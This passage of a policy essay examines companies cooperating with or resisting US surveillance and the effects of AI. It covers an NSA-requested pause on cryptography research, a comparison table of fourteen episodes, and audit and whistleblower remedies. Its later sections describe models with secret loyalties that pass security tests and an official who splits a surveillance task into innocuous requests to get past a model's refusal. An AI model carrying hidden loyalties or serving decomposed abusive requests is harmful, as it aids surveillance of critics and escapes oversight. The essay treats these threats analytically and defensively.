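Reuters' account is more specific, and all three companies probably cut back, though they may not all have stopped completely. A company that left the work to a few people in contact with the NSA could be described as having either paused or continued.

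The NSA was also considering longer-lasting restrictions. Reuters' sources described three proposals that the agency had shared with the companies:

- people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work;
- companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI;
- the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

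Reuters could not determine whether these measures would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The government often requires security clearances for secret contract work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has traditionally controlled encryption exports.

Altman said on a podcast released on December 6 that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide who saw such work and when. In June, however, he had objected to the government choosing OpenAI's customers. One explanation is that encryption is a special case, as he said. Another is that OpenAI loses sales when a model is delayed but loses very little when a code-breaking result is delayed.

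### The case for quiet cooperation

An attacker can use a weakness in encryption as soon as it is published, but replacing the encryption on the world's computers takes years. Some equipment has built-in encryption that will stay in place for as long as the equipment lasts. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

Theft is almost as serious a risk as publication. AI companies are largely responsible for their own security, and a foreign agency that broke into one could take years of code-breaking research in a single operation. Stopping the research would limit how much an agency could steal.

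Secrecy about details is also normal in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a product usually tells the manufacturer privately and waits for a fix before publishing. In this case the affected products include much of the internet, so it makes sense to involve a government that can warn many organisations at once. A formal rule would have taken longer, and officials would have had to explain publicly why they needed it. VandeHei called their approach "smart, proactive thinking".

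Officials and companies also wanted to avoid a panic, but secrecy did not entirely prevent one. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the December 2 warning. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, by the cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian (2026), argued that people were panicking because they lacked solid information, and that panic was an expensive way to carry out major upgrades. Naming the affected algorithms without describing the weaknesses might have calmed people who did not use them, though attackers would also have learned where to look.

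### Regulation without a court

Yahoo could fight its directives in the secret surveillance court, but when the NSA asked the AI companies to pause, it issued no known order that they could challenge. The companies' transparency reports would not reveal the request, which the public learned of from anonymous sources.

The companies could in principle have said no, but the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had already punished Anthropic for one refusal that year. An AI company that wants government customers, or fears another export directive, may find it hard to turn down an NSA request. A law that set out who could impose a pause, for how long and on what evidence would give the company a basis for contesting one. It would also let Congress see how often the government used the power.

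The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects the American government's communications and breaks into those of other countries. A weakness in common encryption endangers American systems, but it also lets the agency read foreign messages until their senders switch to something better. If only the NSA saw each finding at first, it would have time to use it before anyone else could respond. The government already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them for spying. Soghoian thinks it is biased towards secrecy, and he wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak for the government on encryption. Outsiders have good reason to share his doubts, because the NSA earlier promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that probably contained a backdoor.

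The NSA's conduct in December was more reassuring. Within months of the companies' first disclosures, it told the public to replace vulnerable encryption. An agency that cared only about spying would have kept quiet, because its foreign targets can follow the same advice. But nobody outside the government can tell whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses earlier. The companies said the flaws had always existed, and Soghoian asked whether the NSA had already found them.

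### Goldwasser's objection to slowing research

The strongest criticism of the pause itself came from Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed closer coordination with security agencies and accepted that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, but she objected to slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and she did not think mathematical discoveries would stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is common among cryptographers.

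Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their joint statement, agreeing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the reports are right, the companies had privately accepted a pause and were publicly endorsing an argument against it. The citation may have been the closest they could come to open protest while they were still consulting the government about what to say.

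One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause had lasted about two-thirds as long as the American lead. The comparison is rough, since a country could be behind in general AI models and ahead in cryptography. But the pause depends on the belief that nobody else will soon find the same weaknesses.

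The NSA could reply that it has already told everyone to abandon the older methods, so more research into breaking them would mostly help attackers. This is a good argument, but it does not apply to the newer standards, which will have to protect governments and banks for decades. If those standards have a serious flaw, it would be much better to find it before everyone adopts them. A short pause in research on breaking old encryption seems easier to justify than one that also covers its replacements. The reports do not make clear how broad the NSA's request was.

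### The dispute over academic cryptography in the 1970s

The NSA faced a similar problem when university researchers began to publish serious work on encryption. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that papers at an upcoming conference might break arms export rules. He wrote as a private member, and the agency denied any part in the letter. Stanford's lawyer advised Martin Hellman, a professor there, to present two students' papers himself, because a long court case could harm a student's career more than a professor's. Hellman did so, and the government did not prosecute him.

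In 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on two encryption inventions under patent law, then lifted both after protests. That year the Justice Department advised that using arms export rules to stop researchers from publishing was unconstitutional. In the early 1980s the NSA settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send the agency their papers before publication and were free to ignore its advice.

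The academics of the 1970s worked at many universities and needed little more than paper and a modest computer. The most capable AI models belong to a handful of companies, so the NSA can now halt a large part of American research by persuading three of them. Its proposals would also affect those companies' foreign specialists. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify the work of some cryptographers from other countries and then forbid them to read it.

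## What explains why companies cooperate or resist

Anthropic refused two of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, yet by autumn it had reportedly paused cryptography research because the NSA asked. A single label such as "defiant" would not have predicted both responses. The table below compares fourteen episodes on seven factors that might explain whether a company cooperates or resists. "None known" means only that no evidence has become public.

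| Episode | Legal compulsion | Reliance on the state | Foreign customers | Able to comply | Secret request | Staff pressure | Leaders' views | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 2001 | None | High | Minority | Yes | Yes | None known | Not known | Helped |
| Qwest, 2001–02 | None | High | Few | Yes | Yes | Lawyers objected | Thought it unlawful, by the chief executive's account | Refused lasting access |
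| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Directives, then a court order | Low | Many | Yes | Yes | None known | Opposed | Fought, lost, complied |
| Yahoo, 2015 | Court order | Low | Many | Yes | Yes | Security team kept out | Expected to lose | Complied |
| Microsoft, 2013–18 | Warrants and secrecy orders | Some | About half of revenue | Yes | Often | None known | Favoured lawsuits | Complied with most, sued over some |
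| Apple in the US, 2016 | Court order | Low | Most of sales | Only with new software | No | None known | Opposed | Fought until the FBI withdrew |
| Apple in China, 2018 | Data law | High, for market access | Most of sales | Yes | No | None known | Objected, then accepted | Complied |
| Apple in Britain, 2025–26 | Binding notice | Low | Most of sales | Only by changing its encryption | Yes, until a leak | None known | Opposed | Withdrew a feature and sued |
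| Signal, 2016–26 | Subpoenas | None known | Many users | Barely | At first | None known | Opposed to storing data | Gave the little it had |
| Telegram and US requests, to August 2024 | Weak | Low | Many users | Yes | Not known | None known | Opposed | Rarely disclosed |
| Telegram and US requests, late 2024 | Founder facing French charges | Low | Many users | Yes | Not known | None known | Softened | Disclosed far more |
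| Anthropic, February 2026 | None, but threats | Some | Some | Yes | No | None known | Opposed two uses | Refused two terms |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | None | Some | Many | Yes | No | After the deal | Accepted lawful uses | Agreed, then amended |
| Google, April 2026 | None | Some | Many | Yes | Partly | Strong | Accepted lawful uses | Agreed |

One fairly strong pattern in the table is that companies with the data and an enforceable order against them usually complied in the end, whatever they did at first. Apple's American case is an exception, and it ended because the FBI found another way into the phone. The other factors are harder to judge from a table because several of them change at once from row to row.

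### Pairs of similar cases

Comparing pairs of cases that are alike in most respects helps with this problem, because the remaining differences are the most likely causes of different results. None of the pairs here is perfectly matched.

AT&T and Qwest answered similar requests differently, so neither the law nor reliance on the state is enough to explain a carrier's response. The comparison gives some support to the idea that leaders' views matter, if a general counsel counts as a leader. But AT&T already had a long working relationship with the NSA, and the table has no column for that. A company with such a relationship has to decide whether to stop helping rather than whether to start, and this difference may explain more than anybody's opinion of surveillance.

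Yahoo's cases in 2008 and 2015 are better evidence that a defeat discourages a company from fighting again than that leadership determines whether it resists, though one company's record can't prove either. Yahoo changed its chief executive and its general counsel between the two cases, but the legal position changed as well. Marissa Mayer, the new chief executive, had also said she was proud of the earlier fight, so one would have expected more resistance under her than Yahoo offered.

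Telegram offers the clearest comparison. The app, the stored data and the founder, Pavel Durov, were the same before and after his arrest in August 2024, so the arrest is the obvious cause of the jump in disclosures to American investigators. Even if part of the jump came from investigators sending more requests, they had reason to expect answers only because Telegram had announced a new policy. France made the arrest, but American investigators also benefited, so Telegram seems to have changed its general approach rather than just settling with one government.

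An earlier arrest that Eichensehr mentions had a different result. In March 2016, Brazilian police detained Facebook's vice-president for Latin America because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not obeyed a court order to hand over users' messages. WhatsApp said it did not store the messages, and the executive was released the next day. Arresting an executive can make a company hand over data only if the company has kept it.

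Apple had the same chief executive when it fought the FBI, moved its Chinese customers' data and received the British notice, so his views can't explain why the company went to court in the United States and Britain but complied in China. The legal setting is a better explanation, since Apple had access to an independent court in the first two countries but not in China. The clarity of the law seems to matter less, because Apple fought the British notice even though it rested on a more explicit statute than the American order did. However, the requests were different, and Apple had far more money to lose in China. None of these cases combines a fair court with such a large potential loss, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference was due to money.

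Anthropic and OpenAI considered similar terms in the same week, and no law required either to accept. Leaders' views best explain why Anthropic refused and OpenAI made a deal, partly because Dario Amodei had published his case for limits on AI surveillance a month before the deadline, so his opinion is known independently of the refusal. But OpenAI announced its deal hours after the government had punished Anthropic, when refusal looked riskier and a competitor could take Anthropic's place. OpenAI also believed that its control over the model's filters protected it in ways the contract did not.

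The disagreement was about particular uses of AI, and the later pause in cryptography research suggests that Anthropic is no less willing to help the state in general.

Concern for reputation does not seem enough to explain how companies responded to the 2006 subpoena for search data. According to *Cooperation or Resistance?*, Google refused the subpoena days before it launched a censored search engine in China, and many commentators suspected that it wanted to improve its image on privacy. But Yahoo, which was also being criticized for its conduct in China, complied. Google also had a commercial reason to refuse, because search was the core of its business and it argued that the subpoena would endanger trade secrets.

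Google is also the best test of whether staff pressure works. Employee protest succeeded there in 2018 and failed in 2026, which suggests that it works mainly when the company has little to lose by giving in.

### Studies of compliance

Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Are some companies yes men when foreign governments ask user data* (2014) used transparency reports to compare how several American companies answered police in other countries. Microsoft's compliance rates were fairly consistently near the top and Twitter's near the bottom, even for the same countries, with Argentina and Singapore as striking examples. Legal compulsion explains little of this difference, because American law left the companies largely free to decide whether to comply.

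Company values might explain why Twitter complied with government requests less often than Microsoft, since Twitter had made free speech part of its brand. But other differences between the companies could also explain the gap. Microsoft ran a large programme to teach foreign police how to make requests, and better requests succeed more often. It had long-established offices abroad, with employees whom a government could threaten if headquarters refused. It was also older and larger, and shareholders may put more pressure on a big company to comply.

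Whether a company cooperates depends partly on which government is asking. *Governance on Social Media Data* (Yu, Shen and Min, 2019) used a regression to study how often Facebook gave data to 105 governments in 2017. Facebook answered a larger share of requests from freer countries and from less stable ones. With the other factors held constant, each extra point on a ten-point freedom index was associated with a reply rate about 14 percentage points higher. National income, the rule of law and Americans' opinion of the country had no significant effect.

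The finding on the rule of law is uncertain. Free countries usually have strong courts, so a regression on 105 countries can't easily separate the effect of the rule of law from that of freedom. Yu and colleagues also had no measure of how well each government drafted its requests. Panao found in *Stalker states* that democracies are more likely to ask Facebook for data, so a company's overall rate depends partly on which governments ask.

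Public fights are a poor guide to routine disclosure. Yahoo had already fought the government in secret when it published its first transparency report, which showed that it gave the US government data in 92 percent of cases, according to eWeek's *Online Services' Transparency Reports Still Fall Short on Data Demands*. Techdirt's *US And EU Nations Request The Most User Data From Tech Companies* (2023) described a comparison of Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft between 2013 and 2021. Apple disclosed data most often, in 82 percent of cases, despite its public fight over San Bernardino. However, a company that sells privacy software compiled those figures, and Apple receives a different mix of requests from the other companies.

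Company policies also explain little about why companies cooperate or resist. In *Recent Trends in Cross-Border Data Access by Law Enforcement Agencies*, Ruohonen (2023) examined the reports of 71 companies, most of them American. About 69 percent said they required a proper judicial process before releasing data, and 48 percent said they tried to notify users. But many of the companies that required a judicial process also said they released some data voluntarily when a request seemed valid. Only a few companies gave details of requests they had refused, and those details were vague.

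Being open about government requests is also different from resisting them. Ranking Digital Rights' *P11a. Data about government demands for user information* scores companies on how fully they publish this data. In 2020 AT&T scored 80 percent, the same as Apple, while Microsoft scored 70 and Vodafone scored zero despite its candid 2014 report.

Publishing these figures may put less pressure on companies than it used to. The Global Network Initiative's *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice about government restrictions* records a meeting at which some companies said campaigners seldom contacted them after a transparency report came out. The campaigners replied that they still used the reports in research and lawsuits.

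### What is left for culture

Saying that AT&T helped the NSA because it had a cooperative culture explains nothing if the help is the only evidence of that culture. A testable definition of organisational culture would be the expectations that a company's staff share about how to handle requests, provided these predict its conduct after accounting for incentives and law. A researcher would need to record those expectations before a request arrived. The expectations would also have to survive a change of leader, since otherwise the leader's views would be a simpler explanation.

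Most of the cases fail this test. AT&T helped for decades, but it also held licences and government contracts throughout. Yahoo's security team clearly expected the company to protect users' mail, but in 2015 managers bypassed the team. Eichensehr considers whether Silicon Valley's respect for privacy influences the companies based there. It may, but an attitude the whole industry shares can't explain why Google and Yahoo gave opposite answers in 2006.

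Culture may partly explain the gap between Microsoft and Twitter, though nobody has separated it from the other explanations. Anthropic's refusal is the other case that culture could plausibly explain, because the law did not require it and the company stood to lose a great deal. But Amodei co-founded Anthropic and made the decision himself, so his views can't be separated from the company's culture until someone else runs it and faces a similar demand.

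Culture may matter more in ordinary work that never reaches a chief executive. Google and Meta together received more than 230,000 American legal demands in 2022, according to *Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries*. Interviews for the paper showed that staff were concerned above all with getting through them. Expecting staff to deal with requests quickly is a kind of culture, though much of it comes from the workload and it has little to do with privacy or patriotism. It would usually lead a company to hand over something.

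### Eichensehr's "Digital Switzerlands"

Kristen Eichensehr's theory combines several of these factors. She took its name from a February 2017 speech in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that technology companies should become a "Digital Switzerland". Eichensehr identifies two claims in that phrase: that the companies are the equals of governments, and that they are neutral between governments.

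The companies' claim to equality with states is at best half true. In 2018 Facebook had 1.47 billion daily users, more than the population of China, and Denmark had appointed an ambassador to the technology industry. But the companies have no territory, and they must obey the law wherever they have staff or property. Neutrality also has an obvious commercial purpose, since in 2017 Apple made about 63 percent of its sales outside the United States and Google's parent company about 53 percent.

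Eichensehr uses a triangle of governments, companies and users to predict when a company will resist. A company resists when it thinks it is siding with users against a government and has a plausible legal argument. It complies when the government and users appear to agree, as when a democracy enforces a law its own legislature passed. This model fits many of the cases, including disputes over encryption and secrecy orders and routine compliance with warrants.

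The model is less clear about undemocratic countries, where a law may not reflect what users want and obeying it may mean helping the government against them. In 2017 Apple removed apps that Chinese customers used to get around censorship, and Tim Cook argued that customers were better off if the company stayed in China. Eichensehr regards this kind of defence as highly debatable. It could be a reasonable judgment or an excuse.

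A more serious weakness is that each company decides for itself what its users want. About half of Americans thought Apple should unlock the San Bernardino phone. The theory could explain a decision to unlock it, because users sided with the FBI, or a refusal, because Apple was protecting its users elsewhere, so it doesn't predict much. Foreign sales are similarly ambiguous, since they give a company a reason to resist Washington but also give foreign governments something to threaten.

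Eichensehr allowed that the companies' neutrality might not last. A terrorist attack might make users more willing to accept surveillance, or governments might make it harder for companies to resist. In 2019 she also thought that selling AI to armed forces could end neutrality. Because selling to no military might be bad business and selling to all of them would be dangerous, companies might align themselves with their own government and its allies. That forecast has held up well. By May 2026 eight companies had agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and even Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans.

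### Samuel's argument against relying on later resistance

Ian Samuel asks whether resistance works at all. He doubts that a company can safely collect data about its users and count on refusing the government later. He is criticizing Rozenshtein, who expects such refusals to hamper surveillance considerably.

Samuel's reasons concern all three branches of government. Congress has already given investigators broad powers. For example, a grand jury can subpoena records without probable cause, and companies' objections seldom succeed. When courts have read these powers narrowly, Congress has generally widened them. Judges have long required private parties to help law enforcement, even without a specific statute. When Congress and the courts set limits, executive officials tend to interpret those limits narrowly and their own authority broadly.

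One of his examples is the investigation of Chelsea Manning, the soldier who gave classified files to WikiLeaks. The government sought Twitter's records on three other people, including their addresses, payment details and the times they had used the service. It had to show only that the records were relevant to the investigation, and it won.

The record in the table supports Samuel on the largest questions. Yahoo lost in the secret court, and Congress overrode Microsoft's victory on emails stored abroad. Companies have won smaller things by resisting, such as limits on secrecy orders, and Apple never had to write software to unlock the San Bernardino phone. Those results are valuable, but the government can still get most of what companies store.

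Samuel therefore proposes legal limits on what companies may learn about people and how long they may keep it. Limiting data in this way can work, since a subpoena to Signal produces almost nothing. But Congress would have to pass the limits, and Samuel's own account suggests that it usually sides with investigators. Companies could adopt them voluntarily, but many make money from the data. The proposal also has little bearing on a dispute like Anthropic's, because the Pentagon wanted to use its model and did not need its stored data.

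### Limits of the comparison

The table's fourteen rows, several of them about the same company, are too few to separate the effects of seven factors. Even if each factor were simply present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations. Some entries are also circular. Yahoo's leaders count as opposed in 2007 mainly because Yahoo fought, so their views can't independently explain the fight. Durov and Amodei are among the few leaders whose opinions were on record beforehand.

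Much of the evidence is also hidden. Bellon, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters*, collected the national security letters that companies had published after gag orders ended and compared them with the government's totals. Companies had published only 0.3 percent of the letters issued between 2015 and 2020. Google and Apple had published the most, with 272 and 45 letters in the whole collection.

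Bellon and colleagues also added up the ranges in companies' transparency reports. The government had issued more letters than these companies could have received even at the top of their ranges, so a significant share must have gone to other companies. One government report also overstated the number of requests made through these letters in 2021 by more than 7,000, and officials agreed to correct it only after the researchers pointed out the error.

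The known cases probably exaggerate the importance of leaders and staff, and understate the importance of habit and long working relationships. A company with outspoken leaders or angry employees is likely to leave a public record through a lawsuit, a leak or a resignation, while a company where the same few people have quietly answered an agency's requests for years may leave none.

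## How AI companies' choices could affect surveillance, misuse and oversight

A telephone or email company can hand an agency millions of messages, but the agency then needs people to read them. An AI company can supply a model that reads them. The company may also keep some control of the model while the agency is using it, as OpenAI says it does with its filters. AT&T, by contrast, had no control over an email after forwarding it to the NSA. Because of how the company trained it, the model may also refuse a task even on a classified network where the company can't see the request.

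The US government is trying to take much of this control away. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum also requires systems to be "steerable", meaning that someone can shape their behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. It does not mention refusals, but a model that declines lawful tasks may not meet this requirement.

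### Why bulk data used to require many people

During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights groups and anti-war demonstrators, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. At that rate of roughly 67 people per agent, monitoring ten million people would have taken about 150,000 agents.

Agencies can now buy data on far more people than that. Much of it comes from code inside ordinary phone apps and from advertising auctions, which broadcast a phone's location and identifier thousands of times a day, according to material published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026). The data is also cheap. Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid $420,000 for location data from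 tens of millions of phones, which works out at about two cents a phone or less.

The heads of the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency confirmed in March 2026 that their agencies buy such data, according to a letter from the Colorado Attorney General (2026). In June the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that the government needs a warrant to compel a company to disclose even a short period of someone's location history. Agencies maintain that this rule does not cover data they buy.

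Until recently, making sense of the data took much more work than buying it. Programs such as Palantir's Gotham linked records that shared a name or telephone number, but analysts had to sort the material into categories first. Just Security explains that language models can work directly from raw reports, transcripts and posts. In recent studies, models matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some people in a set of interviews from which researchers had removed the identifying details. An analyst can also name an opinion and ask the model who in the data seems to hold it.

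Scott's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* cites a *New York Times* report that Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to allow the "collection and analysis of unclassified, commercial bulk data on Americans".

### The cost of reading a million people's messages

A rough calculation shows how much labor mass surveillance would take without an AI model. Suppose an agency wants to read every message a million people write, and each person writes 40 messages a day of 15 words each. An analyst who reads 240 words a minute would need two and a half minutes to read one person's daily messages, and about 41,700 hours to read everyone's. If analysts read for six hours a day, 220 days a year, the agency would need about 11,500 of them to keep up. At $100,000 a year each, they would cost about $1.15 billion a year.

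AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. The 600 words make about 800 tokens, and with another 200 tokens of instructions for each person, the model would read a billion tokens a day. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Reading the messages would therefore cost $1,250 a day, and writing a 50-token note on each person would cost $500. The total is about $640,000 a year, and the analysts would cost about 1,800 times as much. Even if the model first wrote 500 tokens of reasoning about each person, the total would be about $2.5 million a year, or the cost of 25 analysts.

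These figures leave out the cost of obtaining the messages, and a classified system would probably cost more to run than OpenAI's public service. They also leave out the model's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, the agency would have 1,000 false leads a day, and checking them at half an hour each would take about 140 analysts. The number of analysts would no longer limit how many people the agency could watch, but it would still limit how well the agency could check its suspicions.

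An agency might also skip the checks. Just Security cites a study in which five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20 to 60 percent. It also says that analysts may expect more blame for ignoring a real warning than for acting on a false one. A person wrongly flagged could be put on a watchlist and find it almost impossible to challenge the listing.

### Officials who no longer need many staff

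Surveillance programmes have also needed people willing to run them, and some of those people objected or disclosed what they knew. Qwest's lawyers opposed giving the company's call records to the NSA, a retired technician described AT&T's secret room, and Yahoo's head of security resigned over the email scanning. The Army's programme became public in 1970 because a former captain, Christopher Pyle, wrote about it. An official who could give this work to an AI model would need to persuade fewer people and would involve fewer people who might disclose it.

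Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, take this argument much further. Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. Davidson and his co-authors expect AI that surpasses human experts to weaken that dependence in three ways:

- leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them;
- the people running an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, for instance in military robots that pass their security tests;
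- a few officials could have sole access to the best systems for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons development.

*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay about Anthropic's 2026 model, adds that similar hacking ability will probably spread to other companies and eventually to open models. A small group might then disrupt important computer systems at a critical moment without overwhelming force.

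An AI-enabled coup in an established democracy is still speculative. AI would have to take over many jobs that people now do, including armed ones. Courts, state governments and much of the military could still resist. But even without a coup, a few dozen officials could probably use current models to compile files on a president's critics, work that took the Army 1,500 agents. AT&T's employees helped the NSA for decades, so staff were never a reliable safeguard, but a programme with very few staff loses even that protection.

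AI companies can make such abuse harder in several ways. If a contract limits how officials may use a model, the company can object to violations, but only if it finds out about them, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Logs may be more useful, because an agency can record every instruction and answer, which would leave better evidence than a conversation between two officials. But the agency controls those logs, and anyone planning an abuse could hide or delete them unless someone outside the chain of command had a copy.

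A model trained to refuse harmful requests can block some misuse even when the company can't see how the model is being used. It might well stop an official who openly asked for a list of the president's critics. It would be less likely to stop one who split the job into three requests: match these phone locations to addresses, summarise these posts, and rank the results. Each request could pass for ordinary intelligence work. The official could also lie about the purpose or switch to another model.

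An AI company may also be a danger itself. Davidson and colleagues list the leaders of AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, among those most likely to attempt a coup. They recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and advise governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would reduce the harm one disloyal company could do, but would also make it easier for a government to replace a company that refused an abusive request.

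### Do companies' refusals protect the public?

Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI for classified work, because competitors accepted the Pentagon's terms. The June memorandum makes replacing a supplier easier, because it gives agencies 120 days to find ways to adopt models from several suppliers quickly. A refusal therefore blocks a use of AI only if every other capable supplier refuses too.

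The better defence of Anthropic's refusal is that it caused a public argument. People learned what the Pentagon wanted, and after the backlash OpenAI added a clause about commercially bought data to its contract. In June, Amodei urged Congress to stop agencies from buying data that would otherwise require a warrant. A secret refusal would have had little of this effect. Agencies can make important requests without publicity, as the NSA did when it asked for a pause in cryptography research.

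Agencies may not need a willing supplier, since they can download an open-weight model and run it themselves. The White House memorandum tells agencies to adapt open-source models as well as commercial ones, and lets them build their own. Defenders of company limits can argue that the best closed models are more capable, and that an agency running its own model needs engineers and computing power, which brings in more people who might object. That argument has some force for difficult work such as hacking, but very little for reading messages, where a model from 2025 would probably be good enough. Companies' refusals may therefore only delay that kind of surveillance.

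Others object that companies have no right to decide such questions. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, filed the only brief supporting the government in Anthropic's appeals court case. Writing for the institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." In his view, the officials most accountable to the American people should set the terms of war.

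TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which three other technology groups joined, described the matter as a disagreement over commercial contract terms. On this view, Anthropic declined to sell on the terms the Pentagon wanted. A company has no veto if the government can buy the same thing elsewhere, so if another supplier will step in, it is harder to argue that executives are overruling elected officials. Thayer's objection would be much stronger against a company that had no competitors or could shut down its model during an operation.

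The memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but that gives little protection if the government's own lawyers consider its purchases of data lawful. Laperruque points out that the executive branch has never publicly explained how these purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment. A company that refuses to analyse the data is disagreeing with the government's lawyers rather than defying a decision by Congress.

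*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate essays on the memorandum by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that Congress should set the limits on domestic surveillance. That seems the best answer to the question of legitimacy. Legislation would give the military rules that a supplier could not change, and Amodei himself argued for a surveillance limit on the grounds that the law was out of date.

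### Rules that do not depend on a company's goodwill

The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which senators and representatives from both parties introduced in March 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying Americans' information from data brokers without a warrant, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026). Law enforcement would need a warrant to obtain Americans' location data by any means, or to compel disclosure of their browsing histories, searches and chatbot conversations. The bill would also require a warrant to read Americans' messages collected under Section 702, with exceptions for emergencies.

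This is the most promising remedy because it would apply whichever model an agency used, including an open-weight one. But it would do little for foreigners. Companies could still volunteer data other than location where existing law allows, and the Foundation for American Innovation suggests that Congress require users' informed consent before companies do so.

The House passed a narrower ban on buying data in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Reformers now hope to use the renewal of Section 702, which the House declined to extend in June by 218 votes to 198. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before their party takes control of Congress in January. Senator Wyden, who wants reforms first, said he had never felt so close to achieving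 them.

Independent audits would examine what agencies do once they have the data. The rules that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June, as part of its draft of the annual defence bill, go only part of the way. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), they would require weapons systems to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses. But the Pentagon's own testing office would check the systems, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The rules are also less specific about domestic surveillance than bills from three Democratic senators, Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and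 Senate*, 2026).

The June memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports that principle in his essay but warns that it works only if the people enforcing it respect checks on their power. Britain has a similar gap. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* found that the government exempts the country's intelligence agencies from many of its AI rules.

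A stronger audit would let someone outside the agency, such as a judge or cleared congressional staff, search the logs of classified systems and compare them with the purposes officials stated. That person could review all three of the divided requests together, whereas the model might receive them only separately. The main difficulty is that agencies would resist giving the auditor the necessary access to some of the government's most sensitive work.

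In October, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would have to disclose who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and any past cases in which the model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would also have to report security incidents such as theft within 72 hours, report serious flaws within seven days of recognising them as serious, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

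These rules could help the Pentagon discover sabotage or a secret loyalty. But all the information would go from the companies to the Pentagon, so the rules would not help reveal misuse by officials. Congress could also require the Pentagon to report to lawmakers, at least in secret, how it uses the models and how often they refuse requests.

Whistleblowers can reveal misuse that officials leave out of their reports. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would bar companies from retaliating against staff who report AI security flaws or violations of the law. Staff with security clearances also need a safe way to reach Congress or an inspector general, because the law does not protect them if they take classified information to a newspaper. But even good protection helps only if someone inside notices the abuse and wants to report it. If three officials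 run a programme with an AI model, there may be no such person, and an outside auditor with access to the logs might be the only one able to discover the abuse.
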